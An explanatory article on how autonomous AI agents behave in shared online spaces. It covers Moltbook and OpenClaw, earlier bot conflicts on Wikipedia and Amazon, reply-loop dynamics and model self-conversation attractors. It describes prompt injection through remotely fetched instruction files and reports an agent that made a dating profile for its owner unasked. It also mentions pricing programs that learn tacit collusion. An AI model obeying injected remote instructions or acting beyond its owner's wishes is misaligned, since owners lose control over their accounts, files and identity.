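# How autonomous AI agents behave when they share open online spaces

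## What are AI agents doing in shared online spaces, and how do they get there?

An AI agent is a language model running in a program that lets it take actions, such as browsing or posting, over many steps without a human approving each one. Since 2024, agents belonging to many people have met in public, in reply threads on social media, in chat rooms that mix several models, and on websites meant only for agents. The best known of these websites is Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in late January 2026. By 29 March, its own counters showed 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026).

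### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. By itself, it can only produce text. The software around it, called a scaffold, provides tools, instructions, memory and a schedule. When the model writes a command in the right format, the scaffold executes it and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. An ordinary chatbot replies once and waits for a person, while an agent can take many steps after a single request, or start without one when a timer fires.

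A model carries nothing over from one session to the next, so agents that run for weeks need persistent memory, which consists of notes or files they write and later reread. Northeastern University's Bau Lab writes in *OpenClaw AI Agents*, "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen." The lab describes a freshly deployed agent as generic, but says the same agent has an email account, a browser and a social media presence a week later. Two agents that start with the same model can therefore be quite different after a week.

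The company that developed a model usually hasn't seen the agents that run on it as their owners set them up in shared online spaces. Developers run release evaluations, which are tests of a model before they make it available. After release, an owner, the person who sets up and runs an agent, picks the model, writes the agent's instructions, connects it to real accounts and lets it interact with agents whose owners made other choices.

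### Where agents meet, and how this differs from a simulation

In a reply thread on a human social network, an agent's account appears among human accounts. The people in the thread may not know that it is an agent, and other agents may be there too. In a public chat room, every participant receives every message and has to judge when to speak. The makers of OpenClaw, the scaffold that most agents on Moltbook use, evidently expect agents to have trouble with this. Their default operating instructions, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, tell the agent to stay silent when someone has already answered or when its reply would amount to "yeah" or "nice", and not to respond several times to the same message. Public chat rooms also often have a mixed-model population, meaning agents that run on different underlying models. Agent-only networks such as Moltbook are designed for agents to post and people to watch.

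Most earlier research on groups of agents took place in closed simulations. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) contrast Moltbook with a well-known sandbox study by Park and colleagues (2023), in which agents organised social events and formed relationships. The researchers gave those agents goals, memory and a social context in order to bring out social behaviour. Ayan observes that a controlled setting fixes the population, the environment and the rules of interaction, which makes behaviour easier to study but limits what can be inferred about the outside world.

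In open settings, nobody chooses the participants. Owners act independently, and their agents run on different models with different objectives and instructions. An outsider cannot be sure which accounts are agents acting alone and which have a person typing.

What the agents do there also has effects outside these spaces. In the first days of Moltbook, one agent posted that its owner had given it remote control of an Android phone, which it had used to open Google Maps and scroll through TikTok. It included a link to a guide so that others could do the same. OpenClaw agents can read and write files on the owner's computer and run commands on it. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warns that file paths can reach beyond the agent's working folder to the rest of the machine unless the owner turns on a separate isolation feature. An instruction that an agent picks up on a forum can therefore affect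 someone's inbox or files.

No experimenter is in charge, so no one can hold conditions fixed, run the week again with one thing changed, or stop everything when it goes wrong. Researchers mostly work from the posts they can download. The closest thing to an experiment came when the site's operators changed its rules several times while researchers happened to be collecting data.

### One agent's cycle on Moltbook

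OpenClaw is free, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs continuously on the owner's computer, and the owner talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. The AI model behind it usually runs elsewhere, and owners can choose Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's models, among others. The software spread quickly. On 30 January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison counted over 114,000 stars (roughly, user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub (*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, 2026). By 2 March it had 247,000.

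An owner who wants to send an agent to Moltbook starts with the persona file, SOUL.md, a page of plain text about who the agent is and how it should behave. OpenClaw loads it at the start of every session. Owners can write their own or keep the default, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The template encourages the agent to have opinions and to find things amusing or boring, forbids it to leak private matters into public spaces, and invites it to revise the file as it learns who it is, provided it tells the user.

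In *When Agents Talk*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) attributes agents' behavior mostly to their owners. It calls this "delegated agency", in which people define the instructions and automated systems carry them out alongside other such systems. That seems right when the owner has written a detailed persona. It fits less well when the owner has left OpenClaw's template unchanged, since the agent's tendency to express opinions then comes from OpenClaw.

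To have an agent join Moltbook, its owner sends it one message with a link to the site's instruction file, skill.md, and asks it to follow the instructions. In OpenClaw, a skill is a set of written instructions for a particular task, sometimes with small programs attached. Moltbook's skill contains commands for downloading several files and for using the site's API, the interface that lets programs operate the site. The agent uses these commands to register an account and get a key, which works like a password for its later requests. It then sends a claim link to its owner, who posts on X to confirm ownership. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, registration takes a single request with no check on who is making it, and a human confirms ownership only afterwards.

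To bring the agent back to its new account, skill.md includes a short entry for the agent to add to HEARTBEAT.md, its list of recurring tasks. A heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals to check for tasks. According to the OpenClaw documentation, when the timer fires, the scaffold sends the model a standard message telling it to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and not revive tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards, so the owner never notices that the agent was awake.

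If enough time has passed since the last visit to Moltbook, the agent fetches another file, heartbeat.md, from the site's server and works through it. Until about 1 March 2026, this file was an eight-step checklist. The agent looked at the feed and might comment or write a post. A redesign then cut the list to four steps and put replies to activity on the agent's own posts first. The model determines whether the agent writes anything and what it writes, based on one long text that contains the persona, the checklist and other agents' posts. The site's files also included encouragement, such as "be the friend who shows up", and limits on activity. From 31 January, an agent could make at most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart. From 8 February, a new agent could make no more than three posts, 20 comments and one new forum in its first 24 hours.

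OpenClaw's default instructions require the agent to ask before it posts anything in public. In practice, once the owner has asked it to join Moltbook, the agent posts there on a timer without asking each time.

Before the session ends, the agent saves the time of its visit. It may also write a note in its daily log, a dated file that OpenClaw recommends reading on the same day and the next. Another file, MEMORY.md, holds what the agent has chosen to keep for longer. Because this file contains personal information, the default instructions prohibit the agent from loading it in group chats and other shared settings. After the session, the agent is idle until the next heartbeat.

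OpenClaw's documentation describes persistent memory across sessions at length, which does not fit the general claim by Zerhoudi and colleagues that agents on Moltbook have none. However, Moltbook's entry at launch required an agent to store only a timestamp. Whether an agent remembered whom it had argued with last week depended on the notes it kept.

The session a heartbeat runs in is a less visible default that may matter more. As of July 2026, heartbeats ran in the agent's main session, with its history included, unless the owner chose otherwise. An agent could therefore read strangers' posts while its owner's private conversations were in its context.

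### Thirty minutes or four hours

Accounts differ on how often agents return to Moltbook, mostly because the interval in its instruction files changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February 2026. Willison quoted the entry as it stood at launch, with the condition "If 4+ hours since last Moltbook check". On the same day, Matt Schlicht, the entrepreneur who founded the site, described agents as checking in about every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues also give 30 minutes in their description of the platform, but they found the change in interval when they compared 41 archived copies of the files.

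The rest of the confusion probably arises because agents follow two schedules. OpenClaw's timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with certain kinds of Anthropic login. Moltbook's entry determines whether the agent visits the site on a given firing. Schlicht may have had OpenClaw's timer in mind. Owners can also lengthen the interval, restrict the timer to certain hours or switch it off, so no single figure holds for every agent.

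Willison worried more about the mechanism than the interval. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text written so that an agent reading it treats it as an instruction. Attackers normally have to hide such text in something the agent reads. Moltbook's agents routinely fetch instructions from a remote server and follow them, so whoever controls the site can change what all of them do at their next visit. Willison hoped that the site's owner would never abuse this control and that the site would never be compromised, and six weeks later the site was changing owners.

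### Moltbook's size and ownership

Schlicht built Moltbook with his own agent. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he bought a new Mac mini, installed OpenClaw on it, named the agent Clawd Clawderberg in tribute to Meta's chief executive, and explained that he wanted something like Reddit where only agents could post directly. Ayan dates the launch to 27 January 2026; others give the 28th. The site resembles Reddit, with agents posting in topic forums called submolts, commenting in threads, voting posts up or down, following one another and collecting karma, a running score. People may read the site, but the ban on human posting has been hard to enforce, even with a puzzle added in February to keep humans out.

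How many agents use the site depends heavily on what one counts.

| Date (2026) | Agents | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 32,912 | Agents on the site's home page | Willison |
| Five days after work on the site began | 1.5 million | Agents claimed by the site | Platformer |
| To 9 March | 120,811 | Accounts that had written a post | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| To 29 March | 175,036 | Accounts seen posting or commenting | Ayan |
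| 6 June | 2,895,874 | Registered agents | Moltbook's home page |
| 6 June | 206,839 | Agents verified by a human owner | Moltbook's home page |

The large registration totals are a poor guide to activity. Registering an agent took one request, and nothing stopped one person from registering thousands. When researchers at the security firm Wiz found the site's database exposed in early February, they counted about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million agents, or close to 90 agents each. In June, about 7% of registered agents had a verified owner. A better measure is the number of accounts that wrote something, which researchers put at between 120,000 and 175,000 for the first two months, though one person could still be behind many of those accounts.

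Growth came in one early burst. Half of the comments in Ayan's 61 days of data were posted in the first nine days, and half of the agents had made their first post by day 13. Posting peaked on 9 February at 371,221 posts, nearly all of them short machine-readable commands for minting crypto tokens, and then settled in the low tens of thousands a day. Only 6,059 of the 19,834 forums (submolts) had any posts in the data, and one of them, called general, had 63% of all posts.

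On 10 March 2026 Meta announced that it was buying the site for an undisclosed price. The deal came only weeks after Moltbook first drew wide attention, according to the Associated Press's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Meta's spokesperson praised the founders' way of connecting agents through an "always-on directory", which suggests that Meta was more interested in how agents find one another than in what they post.

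Moltbook has kept running under its new owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, last revised on 7 October) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Posts had grown by more than two thirds since Ayan's figures for the end of March, but the number of agents had barely changed. The two studies may define an active agent slightly differently, but most likely the site kept a fairly stable population after its first weeks and attracted few new agents.

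### Other networks for agents

Moltbook was soon followed by MoltMatch, an experimental dating site that made the news in February 2026. It let agents create profiles and talk to potential matches on their owners' behalf. An agent can evidently join such a site without its owner choosing it. Jack Luo, a computer science student, had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and connect it to platforms such as Moltbook. He later discovered that it had made a MoltMatch profile and was screening candidates, which he had not explicitly told it to do. He said the profile did not reflect him authentically.

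Moltbook ties its verified agents to a person's account on X, but a forum called 1F916, after the code for the robot-face emoji, has no such link. Howard Rheingold (2026), a writer on online communities, quoted its front page on Mastodon in August: "There is no login, no account, and no human in the identity loop". The forum treats whoever holds a given cryptographic key as the same participant. According to the front page, nothing prevents a human from posting by hand. A researcher would have no way to count the people behind the keys.

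## What happened when earlier bots met one another online?

Automated accounts met one another online long before language models. Each of these older bots does one job, such as repairing links or setting prices, by rules its owner wrote in advance. The best-documented ones edit Wikipedia. The site requires owners to run each bot from a separate account and keeps past versions of its articles, so researchers can see what a bot changed and who owns it. By contrast, most agents registered on Moltbook have no verified owner.

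### Ten years of Wikipedia bots

In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues measured how often bots undid one another's edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to about 2010. They searched account names for variants of the word "bot", added accounts from an official status list, and checked user pages to rule out humans and vandals. This left 1,549 bots, each linked to its owner.

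The researchers measured disagreement by reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article. To find reverts, they computed a hash, a short fingerprint of a text, for every version of every article. If versions 1 and 3 have the same hash, whoever saved version 3 has undone version 2. The researchers left out cases where editors reverted themselves or their own bots, and treated several bots with one owner as a single bot. The method works in any language without anyone reading the articles, but it doesn't show why an editor restored the old text.

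*Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), a preprint by Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, reports that over ten years the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans three times. But bots also make far more edits, and per edit they reverted one another less often than humans did.

| Edition | Bots | Reverts of other bots, per bot | Reverts of other bots, per 1,000 bot edits | Reverts of other humans, per 1,000 human edits |
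|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 319 | 104.6 | 2 | 79 |
| German | 178 | 24.1 | 4 | 69 |
| Portuguese | 164 | 185.0 | 6 | 66 |
| Arabic | 132 | 161.7 | 11 | 44 |
| Japanese | 182 | 100.4 | 6 | 26 |

Bots reverted one another almost eight times as often per bot on Portuguese Wikipedia as on German Wikipedia, but one and a half times as often per edit. On English Wikipedia, humans reverted one another roughly 40 times as often per edit as bots did.

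Bots and people differed more clearly in their timing. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, while those between two humans typically came two minutes, a day or a year apart. The researchers attribute this to bots working through articles systematically and having to space out their edits, whereas people can watch a few articles live and respond at once. Bots also returned each other's reverts more often. Among pairs of English bots in which one had reverted the other, 46% had at least one returned revert, compared with 9% of human pairs.

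Tsvetkova and colleagues treated each revert as a disagreement, and so interpreted the bots' reverts as slow, evenly matched disputes that could last for years. They attributed these disputes to Wikipedia letting people create and run bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners.

### What the reverts were for

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, tested that interpretation by checking what the bots had been doing. Both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it, so they knew the site well but were not neutral observers. Their new dataset covered seven language editions through the end of 2016 and contained 561,936 reverts between bots in articles.

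One case involves Xqbot and DarknessBot, a pair that the earlier researchers had mentioned to journalists as an example of conflict. Wikipedia's article on relations between Japan and the United States has dozens of alternative titles, each a small page that redirects readers to the main article. In February 2009 an editor renamed the main article, adding spaces around the dash. The old redirects then led to a page that was itself a redirect, so Xqbot pointed them straight to the new title. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot repaired the redirects in the same way, using the same open-source code. This put the pages back exactly as they had been before Xqbot's edit, so the hash method counted it as a revert of Xqbot, although both bots were repairing redirects after human editors had renamed the article.

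To find out how common such cases were, the researchers sorted the reverts by type using edit summaries, the short notes that bot owners program their bots to leave with each edit. They wrote more than 60 text patterns to do this and checked random samples by hand. Repairs to redirects and to links between language editions made up 95.8% of the reverts. At most 4% could be conflicts over an article's content, and the researchers' best estimate was about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts. For that estimate, they counted cases where the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on a page within 180 days, then removed the kinds of work they had found to be routine.

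The two papers also count returned reverts differently, which explains much of the apparent contradiction between them. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles. Geiger and Halfaker checked whether the reverted bot had responded on the same article, and in 93.9% of cases it had not. Two bots that repair redirects on thousands of pages will eventually undo each other's edits. A count across the whole site can make this look like a feud lasting years, even if neither bot ever returned to the same page to undo the other's work.

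The reply's data include 2013, when bots removed links between language editions in bulk because a shared database, Wikidata, had made the links redundant. In March of that year, a single approved bot, Addbot, undid 146,614 contributions by other bots on English Wikipedia. The 95.8% figure therefore can't simply be applied to the earlier decade. Still, Tsvetkova and colleagues had found that most of the disagreement in their data came from bots that maintained these same links, and they believed the disagreement had ended with the move to Wikidata.

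Edit summaries can be wrong, too. In July 2016 a bug caused CyberBot II to delete parts of references when it should have added links to archived copies, but it still labeled the edits as rescues in its summaries. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, kept putting the text back. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. When Wikipedia editors complained, CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug.

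Another genuine conflict, between FrescoBot and Mathbot, lasted much longer. Mathbot rebuilt its lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics every day and wrote the links in a needlessly long form. FrescoBot, which shortened such links, edited the lists every month or two, and Mathbot soon restored the long form. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, although the bots' owners had no real disagreement about how the links should look. It ended after someone raised it on a discussion page.

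It remains true, as originally claimed, that well-meant programs by different owners can undo each other's work for years without anyone noticing, but the evidence that this was common has not held up. Neither has the explanation that bots lacked supervision, which Yasseri, who co-wrote the study, had given to a reporter. In *Wikipedia bots fight* (2017), a research newsletter by Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, Halfaker pointed out that English Wikipedia has a Bot Approvals Group. Owners need this committee's permission for each specific task, and any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot. Among the conflicts they examined, Geiger and Halfaker found none that Wikipedia's editors hadn't already noticed and resolved.

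Two of the original authors have since largely accepted the correction. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on mixed groups of people and machines, describes most long exchanges of reverts between bots as routine maintenance or a reflection of conflicts between the bots' owners. A small follow-up by two student researchers, Newcomb and Mangane's *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, is consistent with this. It examined four busy bots over three weeks of January 2019 and found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. People often reverted AnomieBOT, for example, but 93% of those reverts in articles also removed a human's edit, because the bot had tidied up text that someone else then removed.

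### The $23 million book about flies

The bots' edit loops on Wikipedia were mostly a nuisance, since the page only flipped between two versions. But when two programs each calculate a number from the other's latest number, the numbers can grow without limit.

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

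The growth per round is the product of the two multipliers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

Each round therefore raised both prices by about 26.8%, and they doubled in just under three days. The rules closely match the recorded prices. Applying bordeebook's markup and then two full rounds to profnath's price of $1,730,045.91 gives $3,536,674, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds give about $23,698,700, and the actual peak, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 shipping. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports the same peak and the same rules, rounded to 99.83% and 127%.

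Each rule makes commercial sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut everyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, but could rely on its many good ratings to attract a buyer, then buy the book from profnath and keep the difference. Testing either program against a competitor with a steady price would have revealed no problem. If bordeebook had held its price at $100, profnath's price would have settled at $99.83, and if profnath had held at $100, bordeebook's would have settled at $127.06.

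Prices keep rising only when the product of the sellers' multipliers is greater than 1, and neither seller could calculate that product from its own program alone. If both had used profnath's rule, the price would have fallen by about a third of a percent per round. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise, but apparently neither program had one.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, probably because someone had noticed how high it was. Bordeebook's price then fell to $134.97, 1.270589 times profnath's, so its rule was evidently still running. If profnath had switched its old rule back on, the price would have passed $23 million again in about 51 rounds, or a little over seven weeks.

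The only harm was that a book went unsold, and buyers could see much cheaper used copies on the same page. Other pricing programs cause less visible harm. Some use Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results. According to the 2024 review by Tsvetkova and colleagues, such programs have learned in simulations to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with each other. Nobody has to program them to collude, and their prices are not absurd enough to reveal it. Studies of petrol stations and online shops support the simulation results.

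### Social bots and amplification

Most research on social media bots is about how they affect people. Social bots are automated accounts that pose as humans, usually to gain followers, spread messages or promote products. Estimates in the 2024 review range from 9 to 15% of Twitter's users, but these are rough because many accounts are partly automated, hacked or run by people in coordinated groups.

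The bots on Twitter mainly retweeted, and they had fewer friends and followers than humans did. They gained influence by replying to and mentioning influential people soon after a low-credibility story appeared. If one of those people passed it on, a much larger audience saw it. Large numbers of bots could also distort the signals that Twitter's recommendation system used to judge popularity. People did much of the spreading themselves. Bots linked equally to true and false stories from low-credibility sites, but people preferred the false ones.

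Only 2% of the interactions that the review reports were from one bot to another. Another 76% were between humans, 19% went from bots to humans, and 3% went from humans to bots. The research is therefore a good guide to how automated accounts can push a message to a human audience, but a much weaker guide to a network where nearly all the readers are programs too.

What influence there was ran mostly from bots to people. On Reddit, people who replied to openly automated joke accounts picked up some of the accounts' wording and mood, but their replies had no such effect on the accounts, which were simple scripts.

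### Forums where text generators posted to each other

In 2011, two doctoral students at Cornell connected two chatbots named Alan and Sruthi. Within 90 seconds, the bots were arguing about what they had just said, whether they were robots, and God. In 2015, a Reddit administrator known as Deimorz opened a forum for bots called Subreddit Simulator.

According to Know Your Meme's *Subreddit Simulator*, there were over 250 bots by September 2015, each drawing on the text of one subreddit (a Reddit topic forum). They used Markov chains, which build a sentence by choosing each word based on what tended to follow the previous word or words in the source text. A new post appeared every hour and a new comment every five minutes. People could only watch. The Daily Dot quotes Deimorz's rule, "This subreddit is intended to be watched, not interacted with." More than ten years later, Moltbook's founder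 announced much the same arrangement.

Vice's *Even the Bots on This Reddit Simulator Are Full of Hate Today* describes a morning when the forum was full of garbled insults about fat people and attacks on Reddit's chief executive, Ellen Pao. The bots were recombining text that Reddit's users had written, so the hostility came from people. The bots were not provoking one another, because a Markov chain built from one subreddit's text cannot take account of another bot's post.

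A later version replaced the Markov chains with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which the bots' creator trained further on text from particular subreddits. The results were much more coherent. People were still asked not to post, but an interactive offshoot dropped that restriction. In the offshoot's published code, *ssi-bot*, a bot reads Reddit comments and uses GPT-2 to write a new one on the same topic, and a second model checks for toxic language. These bots could now respond to what other accounts had just posted, which makes reply loops between language-model bots possible.

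### What carries over to language-model agents

The Amazon case applies to agents with little change. Two agents can each follow reasonable instructions and still produce a result neither owner wanted, because the outcome depends on how their responses combine. The warning about counting interactions on Wikipedia also applies. A revert between two people usually means something different from a revert between two maintenance bots, and a reply or an upvote on Moltbook may not mean what it does among humans.

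Similar programs also tend to act alike. In financial markets, most high-speed trading algorithms react similarly to the same public information, so their trades are more closely correlated than human traders' are. According to the 2024 review, these algorithms did not cause the sudden market crash of 2010 but made it worse. Agents that share an underlying model and default instructions could plausibly behave alike for the same reason, even if their owners have never met.

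Wikipedia's supervision of bots does not carry over to AI agents in open online spaces. On Wikipedia, a committee approves each bot for a defined task, and a known owner is accountable for it. Geiger and Halfaker argue that a bot and its developer should be studied as one unit. This is clearly right for a program like FrescoBot, whose owner wrote code that determined in advance what it would do on every page, but an AI agent's owner determines far less of its behavior in advance.

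The biggest difference between these bots and AI agents is that an agent's next action depends partly on the posts it has just read, and its notes can carry them into later sessions. A habit, an idea or a malicious instruction can therefore pass from one agent to another without anyone changing code. Mathbot could have run for another decade without adopting FrescoBot's way of writing links. Its behaviour could not spread to other bots either, and fixing it took a change to one program. Even a pricing program that learns can only learn which price to set.

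Some evidence suggests that agents change in response to one another. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month, found that they posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes, drifted from their stated personas, and converged on the norms of particular communities. Since nobody controlled the conditions, some of these changes could be due to owners stepping in when a post did well. The study also found that agents rarely escalated quarrels and tended to drop out of them instead, which Mathbot and FrescoBot could not do.

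## How do reply loops between bots start, and what stops them?

A reply loop is an exchange in which each bot's reply triggers the next bot's reply. It usually starts because an owner who wants a responsive bot has set it to answer every mention and reply. This is harmless with people, because they eventually lose interest or go to bed, but when two bots with this setting meet, nothing in the setting makes either one stop.

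Cameron Pfiffer has run an agent called Void on the social network Bluesky since about June 2025. According to its published guide, *void*, the software checks for notifications every 30 seconds by default. It skips likes and reposts but passes mentions and replies to a language model, which normally writes an answer. If two such bots always answered each other and writing took no time, each would post 2,880 times a day. The software can be set to skip long threads, but by default it has no limit on thread length.

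A bot that answers only mentions can also get caught in a reply loop. Replies on X tag the other account by default, so every reply is also a mention, according to the notes in Void's memory that Pfiffer published in *Update void* (2025).

### When a thread ends by itself

Most bots answer only some of the messages they see. Let R be the average number of further bot replies that each message draws, and N the expected number of messages in a thread that one message starts. The first message counts as one. It draws R replies on average, and each reply starts a smaller thread of its own, which also has N messages on average. Therefore

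N = 1 + R × N, which gives N = 1 / (1 − R) when R is below 1.

A thread averages two messages when R = 0.5, ten when R = 0.9, and 100 when R = 0.99. When R is 1 or more, the average is infinite, because the rounds of replies add up to 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on, which grows without limit.

Thread length varies a lot around the average. If two bots each answer 90% of the other's messages, one thread in ten gets no reply, and about one in ten runs past 22 messages. An owner who saw only a few short threads could easily conclude that there was no problem.

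If three bots each answer every message from the other two, each message draws two replies, so R = 2 and the number of new messages doubles each round, from two to four to eight. After ten rounds the thread has 2,047 messages, which takes five minutes at 30 seconds a round. Real bots can't keep up this pace for long. Void handles its notifications one at a time, so its backlog would grow instead, and people who wrote to it would wait behind the loop's messages.

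If a thread contains n bots and each answers a share p of the others' messages, each message gets an average of R = (n − 1) × p replies. With more bots, R reaches 1 at a lower p.

| Bots in the thread | Answer rate at which R reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 11 | 10% |

A reply rate that is safe between two bots can therefore cause runaway replies in a crowded thread, and a bot's owner can't control how many other bots join an open space.

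The length of a thread between two bots depends on the product of their answer rates, much as the Amazon price loop depended on the product of the two sellers' multipliers. If Void answers 10% of the messages from a bot that always answers, a thread that Void starts will have 2.2 messages on average. Either owner can end a two-bot loop alone, but in a loop of three or more bots, the rest can continue after one leaves.

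The formula assumes that R stays the same throughout a thread. In practice it can fall, for example when a bot reaches a reply limit, or rise as the thread attracts more bots. People also keep threads going, since each human comment can start a new chain of bot replies. With R = 0.9, five human comments and the bot replies that follow add up to about 50 messages.

### Void's encounters with other bots

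Void runs on software from Letta, the company where Pfiffer works, and as of January 2026 it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. By then it had about 1,800 followers and 38,000 posts, according to Pfiffer's essay *ATProtocol is good infrastructure for AI collective intelligence* (2026). The copy of its persistent memory in *Update void*, from 7 August 2025, lists about 20 known bots and gives rules for dealing with them.

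Several entries in the list are about loops. One describes terribot, an account Void had muted, as "prone to conversational loops". Void's persona file also includes a human administrator's instruction to ignore everything from another bot, gemini.is-a.bot, "to prevent infinite conversational loops".

The notes give more detail on an exchange with an account called kaisertoy, which Void had classed as a collaborative analysis. After a person called the exchange repetitive, Void searched its memory and found that the two had been trading structured messages with little variation. It concluded that they had been reinforcing a shared way of communicating and had produced no new ideas. On X, Void had a long conversation about cosmology and the design of AI systems with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Pfiffer called it "vapid" and told Void to avoid similar conversations.

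Void also talked with Eva, another AI agent on Bluesky. Under its guidelines, Void should watch the length of its threads with other AIs, and Eva is named as an example. When a thread has more than ten replies, which the guidelines define as long, Void should judge whether the conversation still contains anything new.

These notes are good evidence that loops happened and annoyed people, but they don't reliably show how common loops were, because they are Void's own summaries and rarely give the length of an exchange.

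Pfiffer is more optimistic about what happens when agents meet. He describes Void arguing with an agent that someone had trained to imitate Sydney, an early and erratic Microsoft chatbot. After a few exchanges, Void judged it low-quality and stopped replying. Pfiffer interprets this as the network learning through reputation "who's worth talking to", and he sees early signs of collective intelligence among the agents on Bluesky. The Sydney case shows that an agent can leave an unproductive exchange. But according to the notes, most of Void's rules about loops came from people's instructions or complaints, so reputation among agents seems to have done less to stop loops than he suggests.

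### Bots designed to get a reply

Some bots are designed to provoke replies. Willison's *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* (December 2024) describes accounts that automatically replied to people's posts to "respectfully disagree", apparently to draw the poster into an argument. One bot leaked part of its prompt, which called for a clear and respectful disagreement in under 300 characters. The example it gave criticised someone for wanting time to think about a complex issue.

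The bots' purpose was unclear, since Bluesky offered no way to earn money from followers and such replies were unlikely to attract any. Willison quotes a user called rahaeli, who thought a toolmaker was testing software it planned to rent out. The changes in the bots' behaviour fit this theory, but nobody had confirmed it.

By February 2026 there was an established market for similar bots on X. Willison complained of bots that posted bland comments under people's posts, often with a question to "drive engagement", and found that the trade calls the software "reply guy tools". Both kinds of bot were aimed at people. But if one of them reached a bot that answers everything, a question or a polite objection would be the sort of message that keeps the thread going.

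Grok is a different kind of participant because the company that runs X also runs Grok, and it normally posts when a user tags it. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) studied 41,735 of its interactions on X from August to November 2025. Grok most often served as a source of information, but in 19.4% of interactions it supported a user's side of an argument, and in 12.2% it argued against the user, sometimes in long debates.

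Most of Grok's exchanges were short and had almost no audience. It answered about 62% of the posts that tagged it. After 48 hours, 56.9% of its replies had received no reply, and half had 20 views or fewer. The posts that started these conversations had a median of 39,304 views.

The study did not separate human callers from automated ones, so it can't show how often Grok ended up in a loop. Grok's answer rate gives a rough idea of how long a loop would last. If a bot tagged Grok again after every answer, and Grok had a 62% chance of answering each time, the thread would average about four messages. The true figure depends on why Grok leaves posts unanswered. For instance, xAI limits how often people can use Grok, and an account that tagged it often would soon reach that limit.

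Some of the accounts that called Grok were probably automated. One account wrote 123 of the sampled posts, even though the sample contained fewer than one in 400 of Grok's English replies over the period. Either that account was calling Grok hundreds of times a day, or the sample happened to include a burst of its posts.

### What happens to the content of a long loop

The best measurements come from a laboratory experiment described in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report Anthropic published when it released the model in May 2025. Researchers connected two instances of the model, gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom", and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

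In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the two instances soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to profuse thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

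Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to move toward from many starting points, and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. Claude also reached this state in automated safety tests, even though it had a specific task or role and some of the tasks were harmful. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of those interactions.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers a plausible explanation. A model may have a tendency toward spiritual subjects that is barely noticeable in one answer. When it repeatedly builds on its own output, each message starts a little further in that direction than the last. If this is right, the subject a conversation drifts toward should depend on the model, and later results fit that prediction.

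Anthropic repeated the experiment on seven models in 2026, according to the summary *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and was absent from the 4.5 generation onward. Conversations between newer models often shrank to single emojis, including 66% of those between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 55% of conversations between copies of Claude Mythos Preview, the two copies ended up discussing, coherently but in circles, why they could not stop.

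Consciousness was also the main topic in only about 35% of Opus 4's conversations in this later test. The lower figure doesn't necessarily contradict the first study, which counted any conversation that touched on the subject.

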